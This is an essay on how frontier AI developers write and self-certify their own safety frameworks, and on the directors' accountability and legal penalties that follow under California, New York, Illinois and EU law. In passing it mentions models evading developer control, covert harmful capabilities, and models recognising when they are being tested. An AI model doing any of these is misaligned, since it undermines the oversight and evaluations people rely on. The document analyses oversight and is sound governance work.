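# Self-certification of AI safety frameworks by developers and the accountability of directors and officers

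## How AI developers came to write and judge their own safety rules

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most leading developers have written their own rules for the most serious dangers these models might pose, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They also test their models against those rules, decide whether the results allow a release, and publish the decision. Since 2025 some American states have made parts of this arrangement legally binding, but the companies still write the rules and make the first judgement about whether their models meet them.

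The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, uses computing power to define which developers it covers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training on the same model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and carries most of the duties. A company can work out both numbers for itself. But models trained with the same amount of computing power can differ a good deal in what they can do, so somebody still has to test them.

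The law also covers only the worst harms. California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Companies may define catastrophic risk differently in their own documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and deals with the Californian definition in separate paperwork.

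### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document that a developer writes and publishes on how it tests for, limits and responds to severe risks from its models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they had much the same parts despite their different titles.

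A framework normally names the risk areas it covers. The three most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Cohere, a Canadian developer, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, so two frameworks can cover quite different risks.

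For each risk area, most developers then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the developer added safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning someone with only a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same novice could do using the tools available in 2021. The next threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could, once connected to the right equipment, engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

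No test score corresponds exactly to "meaningful". xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, but Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds, reasoning that they leave room for different models and contexts while the science is young. With qualitative thresholds, a person at the company has to weigh the test results as evidence and decide whether a threshold has been met.

The tests are called evaluations. Their main technical difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate its capabilities and so judge it safer than it is. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to full elicitation.

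If a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires the developer to apply safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Others limit what users can get from the model, for instance through filters that block dangerous requests. A framework may also set conditions for stopping if the safeguards are not ready. As of December 2025, METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve covered internal governance, meaning who oversees the process.

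Besides the standing framework, developers publish a system card for each new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Under SB 53, by the day a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models together, and in it the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

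### One model, from test result to release

Suppose that a large frontier developer in California, with procedures like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, has just trained a model named Tern.

First, the test team switches off Tern's safeguards and gives the model to volunteers with some undergraduate biology. They plan the steps towards a known pathogen, while a second group attempts the same task with a search engine. The volunteers with Tern do better, but not by enough to settle whether the help was "meaningful". The team reports that it cannot rule out that Tern has crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results at real companies, several of which released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

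The results go to the safety lead. Anthropic gives this role to its Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. According to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protection. Tern's safety lead decides to treat the threshold as crossed. She asks the engineers for filters on biology questions and tighter security around the weights. She then has the test team try to break the filters and, when they hold up reasonably well, recommends release.

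The chief executive makes the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. Tern's chief executive, who has a launch date and a competitor with a similar model, reads the file and approves.

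The board does less at this point than an outsider might expect. After Anthropic's executives approve the Risk Report, they send it, their decision and the internal criticism of the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the leadership's decisions. Tern's directors, then, receive notice of the decision with a long set of supporting documents, and they can ask questions.

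An outside evaluator may or may not have seen Tern. California requires the developer to disclose the extent of third-party involvement, which can be none. Anthropic has committed to a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. It must also arrange an external review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, by which time the executives have already decided. Anthropic wants external reviews to finish before the board's own review and may later require this.

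The regulator comes last, and Tern's developer does not need its permission to release the model. The developer publishes the system card and releases the model on the same day. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It would also have to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under a presidential order of June 2026, the federal government asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

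Up to the moment of release, then, everyone with the power to stop Tern worked for its developer or sat on its board.

### From the first frameworks to the White House accord

METR proposed the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that the framework committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI adopted a first version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year, though no law required either company to have one.

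Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to be open about how outsiders, "if at all", take part in checking that they adhere to their frameworks, a wording that left each company free to check itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America,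 Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Most of the original signatories kept their pledge to publish. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the sixteen, but not IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Companies had meanwhile begun to assess their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported four shortfalls, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some evaluations that lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the shortfalls, but it also judged for itself that they all posed minimal risk. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

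California then turned the voluntary practice into a duty. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A large developer must now write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The state prescribes the topics and leaves the thresholds and safeguards to the company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and gives public bodies the means to verify their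 claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

A developer may now have two sets of rules, one for legal compliance and one for internal practice. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework covering its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its internal practice and goes further than the law in places. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 to distinguish what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A statement that a company "followed its framework" is therefore unclear unless the company identifies the document and version.

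A year to the day after Newsom's signature, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* makes clear that the one-page agreement is not legally enforceable. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the journalist Basu (2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the outside reviewer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

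Suppose Tern's developer announces that it fully followed its safety framework when it released the model. The testers could not rule out the danger, the safety lead judged the filters good enough, the chief executive approved the release, and the directors found out afterwards. If the announcement turns out to be wrong, who is accountable for it?

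## What self-certification is and what it is not

Whether anyone answers for the announcement about Tern depends first on what kind of statement it is. Most of the reassuring statements companies make about their products bind nobody. A self-certificate is a narrower kind of statement, in which the organization responsible for a product formally states that the product or the organization's own conduct meets a stated standard. The organization bases this statement on its own examination.

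A complete self-certificate has five parts. The first is a claim that could be false, in this case that the developer fully followed its framework. The second is a standard for judging the claim, here a particular version of that framework. The third is evidence, such as the trial with the biology volunteers and the attempts to break the filters. The fourth is a signatory, a person or company that puts its name to the claim and cannot later present it as someone else's opinion. The fifth is a consequence for the signatory if the claim is false, such as a fine, a recall or a lawsuit.

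Tern's announcement contains a claim and some supporting evidence, but it does not specify the framework version, and no officer has signed it. If the testers were later found to have skipped half their work, a critic would first have to argue about which rules applied and who had vouched for the announcement.

The word "certification" can also mislead. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary that test laboratories and standards bodies use, only a third party can certify, and a maker's statement about its own product is a "declaration". American law uses the word more loosely, and carmakers "certify" their own vehicles. "Self-certification" follows the American usage, but in the ISO sense a developer's self-certificate is a declaration and does not carry a third party's authority.

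### Five arrangements that resemble it

In a disclosure, a company publishes a fact and leaves readers to judge it. California's rule on outside evaluators requires only disclosure, so a developer that used none can comply by reporting that.

Self-assessment is the examination that comes before any certificate. The findings can be unfavorable, and the company may keep them private. Tern's testers had finished a self-assessment when they reported that they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but nobody had yet certified anything.

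Self-certification, in which a company assesses its own compliance, is different from self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules. A carmaker can certify its own cars against government rules, and an industry could write its own rules and pay outsiders to check compliance. The two are easy to confuse in AI because frontier developers both regulate and assess themselves. The Seoul commitments are an example of self-regulation, since no statute required them, and Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management initiatives were still voluntary in early 2026.

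In third-party certification, an independent body decides whether to certify. *Annex VII* of the EU's AI Act describes one such procedure. A notified body, an organization that a member state has designated for the job, examines a provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system.

Licensing goes further, because the company has to wait for the government's permission. Nobody in the United States may operate a commercial nuclear reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company that certifies itself can start selling as soon as it is satisfied that its product meets the requirements, and any official check comes later.

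### The European declaration of conformity

The AI Act uses self-certification for many of the systems it calls high-risk, such as software for hiring or for judging creditworthiness. Langley's *EU AI Act conformity assessment explained* (2026) notes that most of these go through a procedure called internal control, and that certain biometric systems are the main group that needs a notified body. Frontier models themselves fall under a separate part of the Act, so internal control is a precedent for developers like Tern's but does not bind them. It does not yet bind anyone else either, because an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

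Under *Annex VI*, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, carries out the assessment itself, with no outsider taking part. It first verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, complies with the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the Act's essential requirements, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

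The certificate is a signed declaration of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to draw one up for each high-risk system, keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market and give national authorities a copy on request. The declaration identifies the system and confirms that it meets the requirements. By drawing it up, the provider takes on responsibility for compliance. The required contents, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity*, include a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility" and the name and function of the person who signs it.

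The company can now attach the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that a product conforms to EU law, and enter the system in an EU database. It must keep monitoring how the software performs, since a declaration that was true when made may later become false. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) treats this monitoring as a continuing requirement and also covers corrective action. If the company substantially modifies the software, it must repeat the assessment.

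All five parts are present, though they are not equally strong. It is very clear who the signatory is. The standard comes from a legislature, so the company cannot loosen it, but some of its terms are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and until technical standards specify the level, the company has to decide what is appropriate for ranking job applicants. The evidence is largely the company's own paperwork, which an authority may never ask to see.

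### The label on an American car

American vehicle law relies on the manufacturer's word to a similar extent but holds the manufacturer to a much more exact standard. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the safety standards. Many of them specify a test procedure and a numerical threshold. In one frontal crash test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour, and a head injury score based on the movement of each dummy's head must not exceed 700.

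The manufacturer decides how to check that a model would pass the government's test. It may crash real cars, run computer simulations or rely on engineering analysis, and it need not repeat the test exactly. But it may not certify a car if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect, even if it missed the problem because its own examination was careless.

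The manufacturer then attaches a permanent label to every car, usually by the driver's door. The label gives the company's name, the date of manufacture and a statement that the vehicle conforms to all applicable federal safety standards in effect on that date. No individual has to sign the statement, and the car can go on sale without the regulator's approval.

The government checks cars after the manufacturer has certified them. NHTSA buys some new cars and has laboratories test them against the standards. If a car fails, the manufacturer must normally notify the owners and fix the fault free of charge, unless it persuades the agency that the failure makes no real difference to safety. If the manufacturer resists, the agency can order a recall. It can also order one for a safety defect in a car that meets every standard, so a manufacturer that certified its cars truthfully may still have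 to recall them if they are dangerous in a way the standards do not cover.

This arrangement depends on two features of cars. First, an outsider can buy one and repeat the test, and two laboratories should get much the same result. Second, a faulty model tends to cause injuries one crash at a time, so the agency has a chance to act while most of the cars are still undamaged. Self-certification seems much less risky under those conditions than it would be for a product whose first serious failure could kill thousands of people.

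### Three verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model contains three judgements that can be compared with the European declaration and the car label. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons, but finds that the model has not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

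Anthropic is the signatory for all three judgements. The card appears in the company's name, and its executive summary gives the verdicts as what "we" found, without naming an officer. A carmaker's label does not name an officer either, so this alone does not disqualify the card as a certificate. It does fall short of the European declaration, which gives the name and function of the person who signed. The consequence is also the same for all three judgements. It is not mentioned in the executive summary and comes from outside the card, mainly from California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The judgements differ in their standards and evidence.

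#### The threshold that the model reached

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 against its own standard, CB-1, using its own evaluations. The verdict goes against the company's commercial interest because it leads to stronger safeguards, so outsiders have little reason to suspect Anthropic of inventing it. But it is not a statement that the model is safe. The reassurance comes from Anthropic's next claim, that it is releasing Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

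Certifying those safeguards would require a standard for how much protection is enough. Describing them as "the same as last time" identifies the measures and makes them easy to compare across models, but it shows that they are sufficient only if they were sufficient last time and Opus 5.5 is no harder to contain. Read as a safety claim, the CB-1 verdict lacks a stated level of protection that the filters have to reach.

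#### The threshold that it did not reach

The CB-2 verdict is closer to a real certificate, since Anthropic claims that its model falls on the permitted side of a line. The evidence is partly a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. Those weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. The reasoning is sensible, but any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to the one about Opus 5.5.

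Anthropic has also changed the standard itself. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that a version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 26 May 2026 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Anthropic presented a change of this kind in the card for that earlier model. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but the critic argues that it raised the threshold by referring to expertise that only a small number of world-leading specialists could otherwise supply. On that reading, the finding that Opus 4.8 fell short of the new threshold does not show whether it had reached the old one.

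The new threshold may be right despite this criticism. A company that learns more about how people make weapons should revise its thresholds, and Anthropic published the revision. But a carmaker whose new model scores 720 in the crash test cannot raise the limit to 750. The CB-2 verdict lacks a fixed standard, or at least one that the certifying company cannot change without someone else's agreement.

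#### The misalignment rating

Misalignment is the hardest of the three to fit into the definition. Anthropic refers readers to the previous month's *Risk Report* (2026) for the basis of the "low" rating. The report's table of contents lays out the argument in eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm without being noticed), that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

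An argument of this kind is evidence, and Anthropic has been more open about its doubts than companies usually are about products they sell. But its rating only describes the risk, whereas a certificate would also have to set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release, as "very low". By September the company's overall rating was "low", and it still released Opus 5.5. That may have been the right decision, but it shows that the rating can rise without stopping a release.

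The rating is also hard to refute. If NHTSA crashes a car and measures a head injury score of 900, the label was false. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the risk from Opus 5.5 may have been low, or it may have been substantial and the world was lucky. Even a disaster would not strictly prove the rating false, since unlikely things happen. A regulator could show that Anthropic had omitted or misreported test results much more easily than it could show that "low" was the wrong word, so Anthropic's legal exposure is much greater for the evidence it reports than for the rating itself.

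#### Where an outsider did take part

Anthropic's card also covers a fourth judgement, on whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic says that external testing produced findings consistent with its own. This testing was more limited than third-party certification. It added independent evidence on this judgement, but Anthropic alone made the judgement. METR (2026) reports that it tested the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement and wrote a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR also says that its work was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any particular threshold, and that its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

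### Is a framework on its own a certificate?

Suppose Tern's developer never makes its announcement. It publishes a safety framework, releases the model with a system card and says nothing more about whether it followed the framework. No officer signs a yearly statement of compliance like the one California's SB 1047 would have required if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Has the company certified anything?

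On the definition above, a certificate asserts that somebody has already met a standard. The framework supplies a standard and a promise about future conduct, so it is not a certificate by itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi doubts that the policy promises much. He reads it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time, and he concludes that it rests on trust.

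It can also reasonably be argued that a company that publishes a framework and then releases a model could be implying that it has complied, because California obliges large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law. American courts already accept a version of this idea in another field. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed a public health programme for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a bill can imply compliance with the rules when it makes specific statements about the service and omits a breach that makes those statements half-truths. A system card that describes a developer's biology tests in detail, but omits that the team abandoned the most important one, looks rather similar.

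The comparison works only for matters the company has specifically addressed. A system card covers one model at one date, but a framework also contains duties that run all year, such as protecting model weights from theft. A developer releasing a model does not have to report whether it neglected those duties since the last release, so its silence about them is little evidence that it met them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports fill part of this gap. They appear more often than a yearly certificate would, and two senior officers must approve them. Samadi argues that documents of this kind make a company's judgement reviewable, because they assign evidence and decisions to particular people. That is an advantage over a bare announcement. Still, an officer who approves a report that the risk is low has not stated that the company followed every part of its framework since the last report, and either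 claim could be true while the other is false.

A developer that publishes a framework, a system card and regular risk reports has certified some things about its models, but readers still have to infer whether it has complied with the framework as a whole. An officer could make that claim explicit by signing one sentence stating that the company complied with a named version of the framework throughout a given period. The officer would have a strong reason to find out whether the statement was true before signing it.

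## Legal consequences of a developer's safety statements

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires an officer to sign a safety certification. However, they can penalize a company for what it writes and says, even if the statement is not labeled a certification.

### How a framework becomes binding

*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, so each commitment works like a rule for the company that made it. If Tern's developer promises to spend two weeks trying to break a model's filters before release but stops after four days, it has broken state law. A competitor that made no such promise in its framework could test for four days, or not at all, without violating this requirement.

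California requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including setting thresholds, using third parties to assess risks, securing unreleased model weights and managing the dangers of using the developer's own models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework without anyone's approval, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

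Because of that 30-day period, a company could release a model after changing its framework but before publishing the change. Suppose the company shortens the filter test from two weeks to four days on Monday, releases Tern on Tuesday and publishes the new wording three weeks later. The Act does not directly specify which version governs the release. It requires compliance with a framework that the company has published, which suggests the old version, but a defence lawyer could argue otherwise.

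A large developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or if it makes a statement that the Act bans. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### What a developer may not say

SB 53 also covers statements outside the framework. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The wording is not limited to official documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post as well as a system card. The Act does not define "materially". In other areas of law, an error is usually material if it is important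 enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. Under that test, a wrong date for one of Tern's tests would not be material, but a claim that the team had finished a trial it had abandoned would be.

SB 53's ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but its penalty section mentions only large ones. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that has trained a model above the computing threshold would break the law by lying about its biology safeguards, yet would face no fine under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

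The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely calls a model safe without looking at the test results is acting in good faith, but probably not reasonably. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended the bill to add this exemption and to reduce the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

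The exemption covers only statements. A company that breaks its own framework through an honest oversight cannot rely on the exemption, although the oversight may count as less severe and so lead to a smaller penalty.

A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid discussing that risk at all. The objection is fair for interviews and blog posts, which are optional, but much weaker for release documents, because a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and can face a penalty for leaving them out.

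### New York and Illinois

An amendment weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating the amendment, which she signed in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original maximums as $10 million and $30 million.

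The amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the good-faith exemption. But New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the state could tighten parts of the law without new legislation.

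Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but the act delays the duties to have a framework and an audit for another year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
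|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Ban on materially false or misleading statements | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Exemption for reasonable statements in good faith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
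| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois also state explicitly that their laws give private individuals no right to sue. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

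The main new element is the Illinois audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement in the United States. Every year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework duty, the disclosure rules and the ban on false statements. A company that becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the duty applies.

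The auditor must know the field, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and it may restrict note-taking.

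The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explaining any material deviations and assessing the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. SB 315 sets a penalty for failing to have an audit but none for receiving a bad report. A bad report could still cost the developer money, since the Attorney General could use it to find a breach of the framework.

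Other states are considering similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a Michigan bill alongside the three Acts and describes an emerging consensus on requiring safety frameworks. It adds that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove some or all of these duties.

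### Three statements about Tern

The effect of SB 53 depends on what is wrong with a statement. Suppose, as before, that Tern's developer announces that it fully followed its framework.

#### A knowing lie

The framework requires a complete biology trial before release. The team abandons the trial halfway. The company's leaders know this and make the announcement anyway.

The Attorney General has at least two complaints, one about the developer's failure to follow its framework and one about the false statement. If the system card presents the unfinished trial as complete, there may be a third. At $1 million each, the total would be up to $3 million. The Act does not specify how to count false statements, so the total could be higher if a court counted the announcement, a press release and an interview separately.

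The Attorney General can show that the statement was materially false without proving that anyone lied. The leaders' knowledge matters because it rules out good faith. The Act does not say which side must prove good faith, but that would hardly matter given internal messages showing that the leaders knew about the abandoned trial.

Finding those messages is difficult because a system card based on half a trial can look much like one based on a whole trial. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that their information shows a violation.

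#### An honest mistake

This time the team finishes every test, but a bug in its software counts some dangerous answers as refusals. The system card says that Tern's filters blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests, but the real figure was 80 percent. Colleagues had reviewed the code and checked a sample of answers by hand, and found nothing wrong.

The claim is false and clearly important, but it is probably exempt because the company believed it and had taken sensible steps to check it. The exemption would be much harder to use if an engineer had told her manager a week earlier that the results looked too good and the manager had ignored her. The manager might still have believed the figure, but publishing it without checking again would no longer have been reasonable.

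Whether the company also broke its framework depends on the framework's wording. If the company promised to test the filters before release, it can argue that it did so, though badly. If it promised to release a model only when the filters block at least 95 percent of dangerous requests, it broke that promise, and its sincerity is no defence. The same bug is therefore riskier for a company that made a more exact commitment.

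SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct old system cards. But once the company discovers the bug, it can hardly repeat the 99 percent figure in good faith, and if it leaves the figure uncorrected on its website, others could argue that it is still making the claim.

#### A promise that cannot be broken

Suppose the company's framework promises only to "apply the safeguards we consider appropriate to the risk". The company could then give its model, Tern, weak filters, decide that they are appropriate, release the model and truthfully announce that it followed the framework.

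The Attorney General could argue that the document is not a compliant framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses thresholds and applies mitigations, so a developer that omitted those topics would have failed to publish what the law requires. The argument is weaker if the framework contains a few bland sentences on each topic. It would be stronger in New York because that state's law includes the words "in detail".

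SB 53's ban on misleading statements might also help. If the company tells the public that Tern has strong protection against misuse, while its own tests show that the filters usually fail, it has misled people about how it manages catastrophic risk, even if it followed its framework perfectly. But a careful company would avoid the word "strong". A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, which is an awkward result for a law that relies on companies to write their own promises.

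### What Europe adds

A vague promise protects a developer less under the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties regardless of what the developer's framework contains. These duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risks that are specific to the most capable models and could have large effects across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

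Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. These duties took effect in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Tern's developer could not satisfy the duty to mitigate by declaring its weak filters appropriate, because the Commission can disagree.

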